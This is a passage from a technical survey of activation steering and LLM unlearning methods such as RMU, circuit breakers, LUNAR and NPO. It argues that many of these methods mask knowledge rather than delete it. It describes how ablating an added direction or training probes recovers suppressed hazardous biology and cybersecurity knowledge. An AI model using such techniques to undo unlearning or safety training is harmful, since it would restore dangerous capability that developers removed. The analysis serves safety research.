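where R(φ) is the usual two-dimensional rotation applied within the plane. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, prove that this preserves length. The turned part still lies in the plane, at right angles to h − p, so ‖h′‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖². Turning by −φ reverses the edit. Dang and Ngo apply it only at selected layers, but every input gets the same turn at those layers, so the edit itself still merges nothing.

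In practice, Vu and Nguyen rotate *to* a target angle θ:

h′ = (h − p) + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the plane is the whole two-dimensional space. The example states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, so a target of 90 degrees sends both to (0, 5). Each state is rotated, the first by about 37 degrees anticlockwise and the second by about 37 degrees clockwise. But the edit can't be reversed from the result alone, because it removes the sign of the first coordinate and with it the direction each state turned.

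This formula preserves the length of every input but loses the angle, so Dang and Ngo are wrong in their separate objection that it changes lengths. They show that a target of 0 degrees does not leave every state where it was, but a state can change without changing length. For example, the state (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and both have length 5.

Vu and Nguyen treat deletion as the special case of a 90-degree target. This is right if the plane passes through each hidden state individually and the deleted state is then stretched back to its old length, as when (0, 4) becomes (0, 5). With one fixed plane, which is what their method uses, the two edits merge different states:

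- Deletion sends (3, 4) and (0, 4) to the same point, while rotation to 90 degrees keeps them apart as (0, 5) and (0, 4).
- Rotation to 90 degrees merges (3, 4) with (0, 5), while deletion keeps them apart as (0, 4) and (0, 5).

Rotating every state to the same angle can even make a feature easier to read. Suppose class A has states at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) in equal numbers, and class B has all its states at (0, 1). Both means are (0, 1), so the class is already linearly guarded. Deleting the first coordinate sends every state to (0, 1) and erases all information about the class. Rotating every state to 90 degrees preserves its length, so class A moves to (0, 1.41) and class B stays at (0, 1). The difference in length is now a difference in the second coordinate, which a linear probe can use to separate the classes perfectly.

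### Moving states along an arc

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) treats hidden states of a given length as points on a sphere and moves each one along the shortest arc towards a target direction μ, rather than rotating in a fixed plane. A state that starts at an angle θ from μ ends at an angle (1 − t)θ, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the state moves. Its length doesn't change.

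With the target (0, 1) and t = ½, the example states move to about (1.58, 4.74) and (−1.58, 4.74). They were 6 apart and are now 3.16 apart, so no orthogonal matrix could have done this. The edit can still be reversed by doubling each state's angle from the target, except for a state pointing directly away from the target, which has no unique shortest arc to it. As t approaches 1, the angles between states shrink, and at t = 1 every state points along μ and only their lengths distinguish them.

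In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much information that remaining length carries. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Probes worked about as well on states rescaled to length 1 as on the original states, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. An edit that keeps only the length would therefore destroy most of what these probes read. This result doesn't carry over to Vu and Nguyen's formula, which also keeps everything outside its plane.

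Aparin and Gaintseva also separate two kinds of arc movement that steering papers tend to treat alike. In the first, every state moves until its cosine with the target direction s has a set value γ:

h′ = ‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) · v),

where v is the direction of whatever part of h is perpendicular to s. The original cosine is lost. With s = (1, 0) and γ = 0.6, the state (3, 4) stays put and (−3, 4) lands on top of it. In the second, every state moves towards s by the same angle and stops if it gets there. States that started closer than that angle all end up pointing along s, while the others keep their differences and can move back.

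*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares a fixed cosine to a latitude on a globe. Its method searches along that latitude for the point that least disturbs other features, which isn't always the nearest. But a latitude has one dimension fewer than the sphere, so any continuous map from the sphere to it must send some distinct states to the same point.

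Preserving length and preserving information are thus separate properties. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an edit that preserves information but not length. After subtracting a fixed average, the edit multiplies the part of the hidden state in a chosen subspace by β² and the rest by β. This changes lengths and angles, but dividing by the same factors restores the state for any β above zero. The table applies each edit to the running example. For the scaling edit, β is ½, the average is zero and the subspace is the first coordinate.

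| Edit | (3, 4) becomes | (−3, 4) becomes | Keeps length | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the first coordinate | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | No | No |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (−4, 3) | (−4, −3) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate to 90 degrees (Vu and Nguyen) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | Yes | No |
| Move halfway to (0, 1) along the arc (You and colleagues) | (1.58, 4.74) | (−1.58, 4.74) | Yes | Yes, with one exception |
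| Scale the two parts differently (Chen and colleagues) | (0.75, 2) | (−0.75, 2) | No | Yes |

### Rotating only some inputs

Even a fixed rotation can destroy information if a method applies it to only some inputs. Suppose the method rotates a state by 90 degrees counterclockwise only when its first coordinate is positive. It moves (3, 4) to (−4, 3), but it leaves a state already at (−4, 3) unchanged because that state's first coordinate is negative. Each case is reversible on its own, but the full rule isn't, because an output of (−4, 3) could have come from either state.

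Vu and Nguyen offer a variant of this kind, which rotates a state to the target angle only if its component along the feature direction is positive. In the running example, it moves (3, 4) to (0, 5) and leaves (−3, 4) alone, so it preserves the sign that the full version destroyed. But (3, 4) ends up at the same point as any state that was already at (0, 5).

In the method of You et al., a gate sets t, the fraction of the way to the target that a state rotates, separately for each state. States already near the target don't move, and those pointing away from it move furthest. If the gate moves a state four fifths of the way from 150 degrees to the target, the state ends at 30 degrees, where it may coincide with a state that the gate didn't move.

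Whether such collisions matter depends on where a model's hidden states lie. If the rotated states land in a region that no other states occupy, no states merge, and a probe could detect which inputs the method had rotated. A plot in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) shows the paper's method rotating the hidden states of harmful prompts while leaving those of benign prompts near their original positions. However, the plot shows only two dimensions, and states that overlap there may be far apart in the others.

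### Unlearning by rotating weights

*Rotation Control Unlearning* rotates a model's weights to make it forget. If a layer computes Wx, replacing W with RW for a rotation R rotates the layer's output. In the earlier example, W multiplied the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 4. After a 90-degree rotation, RW sends the input (1, 1) to (−4, 3) and (−1, 1) to (−4, −3). Unlike PW, which lost the factor of 3, RW keeps both factors, and multiplying it by Rᵀ on the left recovers W.

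The method has to learn R by training, and a rotation matrix for a large model has millions of entries that must satisfy the orthogonality condition together. It gets around this with skew-symmetric matrices, which are those with Cᵀ = −C. The exponential of such a matrix,

exp(C) = I + C + C²/2! + …,

is always a rotation, because exp(C)ᵀ = exp(−C), which is its inverse. If C is small, I + C is a good approximation. In two dimensions, C has zeros on its diagonal and −θ and θ off it, so I + C sends (3, 4) to (3 − 4θ, 4 + 3θ). For θ = 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, that is (2.6, 4.3), while the exact rotation gives (2.59, 4.28).

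The method writes C as a product BA of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, as in the common fine-tuning technique LoRA, so that it has far fewer numbers to train. The new weights are

W′ = W + BAW = (I + BA)W.

W stays frozen. A penalty on ‖(BA)ᵀ + BA‖² pushes BA towards skew symmetry. A second loss term trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with random labels or phrases such as "I don't know". The method needs no retain set.

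The approximation is harmless as far as information goes. For an exactly skew-symmetric C, (I + C)ᵀ(I + C) = I + CᵀC, so

‖(I + C)h‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖Ch‖².

Only the zero state can map to zero, so I + C is invertible however large C is. The edit stretches some vectors slightly but never maps two different vectors to the same one.

#### Controlling the angle

Multiplying C by a number k multiplies every rotation angle by k, because in suitable axes C splits into two-dimensional blocks, each with its own angle, that can be exponentiated separately. *Rotation Control Unlearning* uses this to set how strongly the model forgets for each batch of inputs, with weights (I + βBA)W. A separate detector model scores how closely the inputs resemble the forget set, and a formula converts the highest score in the batch into β. Inputs that look unrelated get β = 0, which leaves the original model unchanged.

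Forgetting doesn't increase steadily with the angle, although the paper proposes the angle as a measure of how much the model has forgotten. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the model forgets almost nothing until β reaches about 0.15. Forgetting is complete by about 0.45, and larger angles have no further effect.

The angles are also very small. The paper puts the entries of BA at around 10⁻⁶. The model, LLaMA2-7B, has hidden states with 4,096 entries, so BA is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and with entries that small it can turn a vector by at most about a quarter of a degree. A reader still receives more than 99.99% of the component it received before, so the method can't be hiding a feature from its readers at any one layer, as the 90-degree turn did. More likely, later layers amplify many small changes that training selected for their effect on the answers.

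#### Several requests in a row

The method is meant for developers who receive a series of requests to make a model forget something, where each new edit may disturb the earlier ones. Rotations avoid this problem when every direction in one plane of rotation is perpendicular to every direction in the other. In four dimensions, for example, rotating the first two coordinates doesn't affect the last two, so the two pairs can be rotated in either order. The paper refers to perpendicular *axes*, which is not quite enough. In three-dimensional space, rotations about two perpendicular axes interfere because their planes share a line.

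Write Cₜ for the matrix BA after request t. The rotation that leads from one request to the next is approximately I + Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁, and the method adds the penalty

‖(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁)Cₜ₋₁‖².

If this penalty is zero, each request keeps the old rotations and adds new ones in planes perpendicular to them. The penalty can't stay at zero for long, because the experiments used skew-symmetric matrices of rank 8, which rotate at most four planes. A fifth request would have no plane left in that weight matrix. Comparing each request only with the previous one seems to make little difference to the results. A version that constrained the rotations globally gave nearly the same results and took three times as much computation for this step at the third request.

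#### Results

In the ScienceQA experiment, the model received successive requests to forget biology, physics, chemistry, economics and earth science. The table shows accuracy after the fifth request, including results for o3, the strongest earlier method in the comparison (unrelated to OpenAI's o3).

| Questions | Original model | o3 | Rotation Control Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, used in training | 99.77% | 11.8% | 0.98% |
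| Forget set, held out | 98.25% | 28.0% | 10.29% |
| Related material to keep | 91.0% | 89.52% | 89.75% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.19% | 79.19% | 79.19% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.2% | 83.0% | 83.2% |

On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, accuracy on held-out forget questions fell from 90.0% to 17.5% after three unlearning requests, compared with 23.56% for o3. The preprint of *Rotation Control Unlearning* reported larger leads over o3 on these questions. For example, it listed o3's accuracy after the second request as 30.0%, while the published version lists 20.17%.

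The scores in the last two rows are unchanged largely because of the detector. CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA don't resemble the forget set, so their questions should mostly run through the original weights. The method also depends on the detector to forget at all. Adding a little random noise to the detector's inputs raised accuracy on the held-out TOFU questions from 17.5% to 20.89%.

An accuracy of 0.98% is also too low to indicate lost knowledge, because ScienceQA questions are multiple-choice and a model without the knowledge would guess more of them correctly. Scores near zero fit a model that has learned to give another kind of answer, as it was trained to do.

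It is less clear that rotation causes the forgetting. When *Rotation Control Unlearning* replaced the update (I + BA)W with the ordinary W + BA but kept the skew-symmetry penalty, accuracy on held-out questions after the first request was still only 1.35%. The rotational form helped with later requests, since accuracy with the ordinary update had risen to 31.85% by the fifth. Without the skew-symmetry penalty, accuracy stayed above 98%, so the model forgot almost nothing. That is surprising, because a baseline trained on substitute answers without rotation reduced accuracy on TOFU from 90% to 25% after one request. According to the paper, the penalty keeps BA small, but that doesn't explain why a larger BA would fail to change the answers.

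The paper reports no relearning test and trains no probes on the edited model's hidden states, so its results cover only outputs. Since the method freezes W and adds BA separately, setting β to zero restores the original model exactly. Even with the rotation switched on, the first edited weight matrix passes on all the information it did before, because I + BA is invertible. Later layers apply nonlinear operations to slightly different inputs, which could merge previously distinct states. The algebra of rotations doesn't determine how much they merge, so a researcher would have to measure it with probes.

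## Does gradient-based unlearning delete information or move it?

In gradient-based unlearning, the developer chooses a loss, and training adjusts the weights to make it small. Several edits can reach the same low loss, and some destroy information while others only move it. The method therefore doesn't fix in advance what happens to the information, as a formula like Ph or Qh does.

Gradient-based unlearning can change only the weights that its loss depends on. Training with a loss on the model's outputs can change weights in any layer, but training with a loss on the hidden state at one layer leaves all later layers unchanged. Those layers would still work if they received their old input again.

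### Gradient ascent and NPO

A language model learns by raising the probability π(y | x) that it assigns to a text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set. It minimizes the average of

log π(y | x),

so it rewards any change that makes the texts in the forget set less likely.

Suppose the reader with weights (1, 0) computes the model's score for the correct answer, so the hidden state (3, 4) gives a score of 3. Training could move the state to (−3, 4), or leave the state alone and change the reader's weights to (−1, 0). The score is −3 either way, so the loss is the same. After the second edit, a probe could read the hidden state as well as before.

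The loss can even favour a model that keeps the knowledge. Gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability of the correct option below chance, and a model can only reach that on *every* question if it still distinguishes the correct option from the others. Picking the least likely option would then recover the answer.

Gradient ascent also never finishes, because log π(y | x) has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that in a simple classifier each step moves the weights by about the same amount, however unlikely the answer already is. They also used gradient ascent to train a model to forget 1% of the invented authors in TOFU. At the sixth training step, the model came closest to matching one that had never seen those authors, and then it quickly got worse. Models trained this way often end up producing gibberish.

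Their alternative, NPO, minimizes the average of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x) / π_original(y | x).

The ratio r compares the text's probability with its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each text,

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

The weight starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less likely, so the text has almost no further effect on training. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.77 at that point. As β approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression on a few nearly orthogonal examples, the distance of the model's weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under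 NPO.

NPO therefore does less damage to the rest of the model. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the forget set. For forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss made the outputs hard to tell apart while largely preserving other abilities. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of the two losses, this method also passed the test for 50% and 90% of the authors. The model answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong details. Surprisingly, a moderate retain loss improved the match with the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the wording of the answers while NPO changes the facts.

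### RMU's target would delete everything

An early version of Li and colleagues' benchmark paper proposed a method called CUT, which was meant to make a model's hidden states on hazardous texts more like those of a novice. For keywords such as "penetration testing", the researchers ran one prompt that called the model a novice at the subject and another that called it an expert, then took the difference between the hidden states. CUT trained the model to add a multiple of such differences to its states on the forget set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it fell sharply on the parts about virology and computer security.

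RMU uses a random vector instead. It minimizes the average of

‖h − cu‖² on the forget set, plus α‖h − h_original‖² on the retain set,

where h is the hidden state at one chosen layer. The vector u has length 1 and stays fixed throughout training, c sets how long the target is, and α weights the retain loss. According to *Beyond forgetting* by Dang and colleagues, Li and colleagues attributed the forgetting to the greater length of the hidden states rather than to any particular direction.

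Unlike CUT's target, RMU's doesn't contain the original hidden state. If the forget loss reached zero, every token of every forget text would have the state cu. No probe of that layer, linear or not, could then distinguish one text from another, so the deletion would be more complete than that of any projection in the earlier examples. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proves that when the loss is above zero, a measure of the statistical dependence between the hidden state and the next token can't exceed a constant times RMU's forget loss. It also notes that collapsing the states to one point is the most extreme way to make them independent of the next token. Its own method, PINT, removes only that dependence and lets the states differ in other ways.

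In practice the loss stays above zero, and a lot of information can remain even when the loss is small. Suppose the two example states have a third coordinate, making them (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0), and the target is (0, 0, 30). The loss starts at 925 for each. If training moves them to (0.3, 0.4, 30) and (−0.3, 0.4, 30), the loss falls to 0.25, and the theorem guarantees that the measured dependence is small too. Yet a linear probe with a weight of 10 on the first coordinate recovers the original 3 and −3. The model's own layers have no such weight. Most transformers also rescale the hidden state before each layer reads it, which makes 0.3 negligible next to 30.

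A common explanation of why RMU models write nonsense also depends on the gap between the target and the trained state. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) models the trained state as cu plus a small random error. Later layers then compute nearly the same thing for every prompt, and the error determines which token gets the highest score. On 3,260 benchmark questions, the highest scores were indeed lower and more tightly clustered in RMU models than in the original. However, the derivation assumes that the error is unrelated to the prompt, and therefore that the information is gone, whereas in the example above the error is a scaled copy of the original state.

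The same paper found that the forget loss doesn't converge when the hidden states are longer than c. This makes RMU less effective at middle and late layers. A variant that adjusts c to the length of each state works at most layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that the gradient of the loss is proportional to h − cu, which has large components along the directions where hidden states vary most. It also found that fine-tuning easily reverses changes along these directions.

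### The direction that RMU adds

In 2024, two researchers spent a few days comparing the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original model. On hazardous prompts, the hidden state changed direction sharply at layer 8, where training had applied the loss, and its length (norm) jumped. They concluded that the model had mostly learned to add a large vector to the hidden state on hazardous prompts, which filled it with what they called "junk".

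To test this, they estimated one added direction for biology and one for cybersecurity by subtracting the original model's average hidden state on hazardous prompts from the RMU model's. They then removed both directions by directional ablation. The hidden states became more similar to the original model's, and the answers became coherent again, though not always correct. For example, when asked a question about influenza, the original model had named a mutation and the RMU model had printed little but line breaks. After the ablation, the model answered fluently that no such mutation was known.

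Deleting this direction recovered about 71% of the lost score on the biology questions and about 45% on cybersecurity. If a score had dropped from 65% to 30%, a 71% recovery would bring it back to about 55%. Much of the missing capability was therefore still in the model, masked by an added vector that kept later layers from using it. This result comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters, though *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* has since tried the same test on Llama-3-8B and on other unlearning methods.

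The two researchers also suggested why part of the capability did not return. RMU's training code changed only the output weights of neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. A neuron's input weights determine when it activates, and its output weights determine what it writes to the hidden state. Neurons that activate on hazardous text may have written something useful before unlearning and now write the added vector instead. If such a neuron used to write (3, 0, 0) and now writes (0, 0, 30), deleting the third coordinate leaves (0, 0, 0) and does not restore the 3.

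This would destroy one route through the weights but leave the information in the neuron's input, as storing PW in place of W does. The researchers' preliminary tests of this explanation were inconclusive.

### Circuit breakers and the trouble with cosine similarity

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful outputs in general. Their main technique, representation rerouting, needs no target vector. On a set of harmful responses, it minimizes

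max(0, cos(h, h_original)), where cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖‖b‖).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Zou and colleagues wanted the new state to be as useless as possible to whatever process had produced the harmful text.

The method worked well as a safeguard. Zou and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with nine kinds of attack and once with no attack. On average across these tests, the method cut the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's score on a conversation benchmark barely changed (from 8.05 to 8.00).

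A low cosine doesn't show that the original state is gone, however. Take the state (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and add the perpendicular vector (0, 0, 30). The result is (3, 4, 30), which has length 30.4. Its dot product with the original state is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 30 × 0 = 25, the same as the original state's dot product with itself. The cosine falls from 1 to

25 / (5 × 30.4) ≈ 0.16,

because it divides by the length of the new state. All of the original state is still there, and a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) still reads 3. More generally, adding a perpendicular vector of length a to a state of length b gives a cosine of b / √(a² + b²), so a long enough addition brings the loss as close to zero as anyone likes.

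Other edits bring the loss to exactly zero without deleting any information. The 90-degree rotation sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and their dot product is −12 + 12 = 0. The same holds for every other state in the plane. Reversing the sign of every entry gives a cosine of −1, which the loss counts as 0. Sending every state to (0, 0, 30) also gives a loss of zero for the example states, even though it destroys everything that distinguished them.

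Zou and colleagues report that the length of the new states often rises dramatically, although nothing in the training controls it. In one Llama-3-8B example, both the cosine and the length began to change sharply at layer 10, the first of the two layers where they had applied the loss. A rotation would have preserved the length, so it can't be the whole edit. Adding a vector to the states would explain the change, but so would collapsing them onto one long vector. Distinguishing the two would require testing what the new states still contain.

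### LUNAR adds the same vector to every state

Gibberish and invented answers are awkward in a product. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, instead move the hidden states for forgotten material to where the model already says that it doesn't know. They start with reference prompts that the model declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. Then they compute

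r = (average state for the reference prompts) − (average state for the forget set)

and train the model so that each state a in the forget set becomes a + r, while states in the retain set stay put. *TULIP* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable strength, a + c·r. The states here are the outputs of one feed-forward block, and training changes only the matrix that writes this output to the hidden state.

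When asked for the date of one contract in PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts, models trained with gradient ascent or NPO gave wrong dates. The LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named the two companies involved.

Adding the same vector r to every state in the forget set preserves the differences between them. With r = (0, 30), the states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) become (3, 34) and (−3, 34), which are still 6 apart, and subtracting r restores them. As with rotating only some inputs, information could disappear only if a shifted state became identical to an unedited state.

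Shen and colleagues tried subtracting r from the edited states, but this recovered almost nothing. Word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 for Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B and rose from 0.012 to 0.160 for Qwen2-7B. Their explanation is that a wide range of states makes the model decline to answer, while a correct answer needs a precise state. Training only approximates the shift, so subtracting r does not exactly restore the original state. If so, the test failed because the reversal was inexact, and its failure is not evidence that the information was deleted.

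The loss also favours a very simple change to the weights. Let W be the matrix before training and x its input. Suppose some vector w has wᵀx = 1 for every input from the forget set and wᵀx = 0 for every input from the retain set. Then

W′ = W + rwᵀ

does exactly what LUNAR asks, since W′x = Wx + r(wᵀx). The vector w detects the forget set, and r is what the matrix adds when it does. The change rwᵀ has rank one, meaning that whatever the input, it can only add a multiple of r. Even when no perfect w exists, the best least-squares solution has this form. (Shen and colleagues derive a closed-form solution with a small regularization term, which makes it slightly different.)

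A 2026 experiment on Llama-2-7B confirmed that the trained change is nearly rank one. Deleting its main direction from the block's output restored all the forgotten PISTOL answers. This works better than subtracting r because it removes the added vector whatever its length. The experiment edited only one layer, while Shen and colleagues tested models edited at several layers. Knowledge learned from many real documents may be harder to restore than facts from a small set of synthetic contracts.

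### Misdirection towards and away from concepts

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues tested whether the choice of direction matters. They trained linear probes to detect concepts such as truthfulness and used each probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as a concept vector λ. One method moves the states in the forget set towards the concept, with the target h + cλ, where h is the original model's state. The other moves them away from it, with the target h − c(λᵀh)λ.

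The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B. WMDP accuracy is an average over biology and cybersecurity, and the last column shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness.

| Target | WMDP | MMLU | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% |
| Towards a random vector | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% |
| Towards truthfulness | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% |
| Away from a random vector | 50.2% | 57.7% | 38.6% |
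| Away from truthfulness | 32.9% | 52.0% | 26.1% |

Adding either vector brought WMDP accuracy close to chance. The choice of direction made little difference to forgetting, but it did determine the side effects. Moving Llama-3-8B's states towards refusal raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 3.8% to 100%, even though those requests were unrelated to the forget set. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, so measuring it would not have revealed this side effect.

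These models also show that a low cosine can be misleading in practice. Zephyr-7B was trained towards a target that added a fixed random vector to the original state, so the target still contained all of that state. After training, the model's states on WMDP had an average cosine of 0.11 with the original ones, and its accuracy was 26.5%. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original state, a cosine of 0.11 means that the vector is about nine times as long as the state. Training may still have lost part of the original state, but we can't tell from the cosine.

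Drawing a new random vector at every step made the method fail, with a cosine of 0.98 and an accuracy of 53.1%. Dang and colleagues explain that the updates cancel each other out. The algebra agrees. For a random target v,

E‖h − v‖² = ‖h − E[v]‖² + E‖v − E[v]‖².

Training can only affect the first term, so the best it can do is move h to the average target. If the random vectors average zero, the average target is the original state. Zou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tried random targets for circuit breakers. Drawing new vectors at every step worked when all their entries were positive, which gives them a common average direction, and failed when they were centred on zero.

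Moving states away from a concept deletes their component along λ only if c = 1. The edit multiplies that component by 1 − c, so it is reversible for any other value of c. Setting c = 2 reflects the states, which preserves all lengths and angles.

It makes sense that moving away from a random vector barely affected WMDP accuracy, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction. Zephyr-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the chance that the cosine between the two falls outside ±0.1 is less than one in 100 million, according to a bound that Dang and colleagues prove.

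Moving away from truthfulness lowered WMDP accuracy to 32.9%, which is harder to explain because there is no reason to expect facts about biology to lie along that direction. The model may need the truthfulness component to choose the correct option, or training may have changed the states in other ways. The drop in MMLU accuracy from 58.4% to 52.0% suggests that some of the damage was general.

Adding or deleting the same concept vectors at run time, without training, did not produce selective forgetting. WMDP and MMLU accuracy either stayed the same or fell together. Training lets the model recognise the forget set, which is the role of w in LUNAR's edit. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge and leave it in the weights.

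### Which methods add, turn, delete or change the readers

The losses can be sorted by what they would do to the hidden states in the forget set if training minimized them perfectly.

| Method | Hidden states at the target layer | Can the forget loss change later readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and NPO | No particular change required | There is no target layer, so any reader can change |
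| RMU | Deletes all differences between them | No |
| Circuit breakers | Deleting, turning and reversing signs all qualify, and adding comes close | Not after the last target layer |
| LUNAR | Adds one vector to all of them | No |
| Towards a concept | Adds one vector to all of them | No |
| Away from a concept | Deletes one direction if c = 1, otherwise rescales it | No |

None of these losses requires a rotation, though a rotation would satisfy the one for circuit breakers. Only RMU's loss requires full deletion, yet the trained Zephyr-7B behaved largely as if RMU had added a vector, as LUNAR does. Training can easily find this edit because it can add the vector by changing the output weights of a few neurons that already respond to the forget set. The edit is also easy to reverse because the later components have not changed, so removing the vector restores their old input.

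Gradient ascent and NPO are harder to classify because they may change the hidden states, the weights that read them, or both. A researcher has to examine each trained model to find out which. If only the weights that read the hidden states have changed, there is no added vector to remove, but a new probe could still recover the answers from the hidden states.

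## What can probes still read after unlearning?

After most unlearning methods, probes trained on a model's hidden states still recover a lot of information that no longer appears in its answers. Probes would also recover some of this information from a model never trained on the forgotten data.

### How an output layer can ignore a direction

A language model's output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix W with one row per token, which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same if every score changes by the same amount. Moving the hidden state along a direction v therefore doesn't affect the probabilities when all entries of Wv are equal, even if they aren't zero.

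Suppose two tokens have unembedding rows (2, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden state (3, 4) gives them scores of 10 and 2, while (−3, 4) gives them −2 and −10. The gap is 8 both times, so the two states produce the same token probabilities. A probe with weights (1, 0) still distinguishes the states, outputting 3 and −3.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They call v ε-insensitive if some number λ lies within ε of every entry of Wv. Let S be the fact that the model should forget, and let μ_S be the average component along v among hidden states that share the same S. The theorem assumes that individual components scatter around μ_S with Gaussian noise of variance τ². It then gives two bounds:

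I(S; hidden state) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; output token | context) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, which measures how widely μ_S spreads. Only the second bound depends on W, through ε. Training could therefore bring it to zero by changing the output layer alone, without lowering the first. If the rows in the example were (2.1, 1) and (1.9, −1), ε would be 0.1. With μ_S equal to 3 or −3 equally often, the output could reveal at most 0.1² × 9 = 0.09 nats, while a yes-or-no fact contains 0.69. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

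The assumptions don't fit real models well. The noise has to be independent of the context, but a transformer's hidden state is completely determined by the context. The first bound is also vacuous when S has finitely many possible values, because the entropy power is then zero. The two-token example needs neither assumption, but only experiments can show whether unlearning produces models like it.

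### Probes that write out the answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of the unlearned model. Each probe started as a copy of the model's output layer and learned to produce the answers in 80% of the forget set from its layer's hidden states, while the model stayed fixed. They tested the probes on the other 20%.

The TOFU experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and 400 questions about 20 invented authors. The unlearning methods were NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and RMU. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Nearly all the methods leaked more from the hidden states than from the output.

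MUSE-News tests whether a model has forgotten a set of BBC articles. In one test, the model continues an article, and the score measures overlap with the real text. The original LLaMA2-7B scored 56.3 out of 100, and three of the five unlearned versions scored 0.3 or less, but probes still recovered a significant part of the articles from several layers. The other test checks for the right keywords in answers to questions. Unlearning lowered those scores only from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4, and probes on the last few layers scored higher than the unlearned models' own answers.

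To test for hazardous knowledge, the researchers rewrote the biology questions in WMDP as open-ended questions and had a language model grade the answers. After unlearning with NPO, SimNPO or gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, Zephyr-7B's own answers scored close to zero, but probes on its hidden states recovered substantial hazardous content.

The probes that generate text recovered considerably more from RMU's hidden states than from those of SimNPO or NPO, although RMU had seemed strongest on the earlier tests. It had the lowest accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. It had also done well when Li and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the right option at each layer.

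The new probes are as linear as the older ones, since each is a single matrix followed by softmax, so nonlinearity doesn't explain their better results. The difference is the task. To pick an option, a probe needs a hidden state at one position in the text that already reflects a comparison of four answers. When writing an answer, it has to predict only the next word, and it gets a new hidden state after each one. RMU may disrupt the comparison while leaving the subject matter readable, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

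A probe that writes answers also has more opportunity to learn them from its own training data. Its matrix has more than 100 million weights in each of these models. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a random split would put about 16 answers about each author into the probe's training data. The other four could easily repeat the author's name, country or genre. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no probe results for a model that never saw the forget set. Such results would show how well a probe can do by learning from its own training data.

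### Classifiers whose weights turn away from their features

Image classifiers make such comparisons easier because they take little compute to retrain and every image has a label. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed single classes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One method trains the network to assign random labels to images from the unwanted class. The network's accuracy on that class fell to 0%, but a new linear probe on the last hidden layer correctly identified 92.5% of the images, compared with 94.0% before unlearning. The network's accuracy reached zero within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout.

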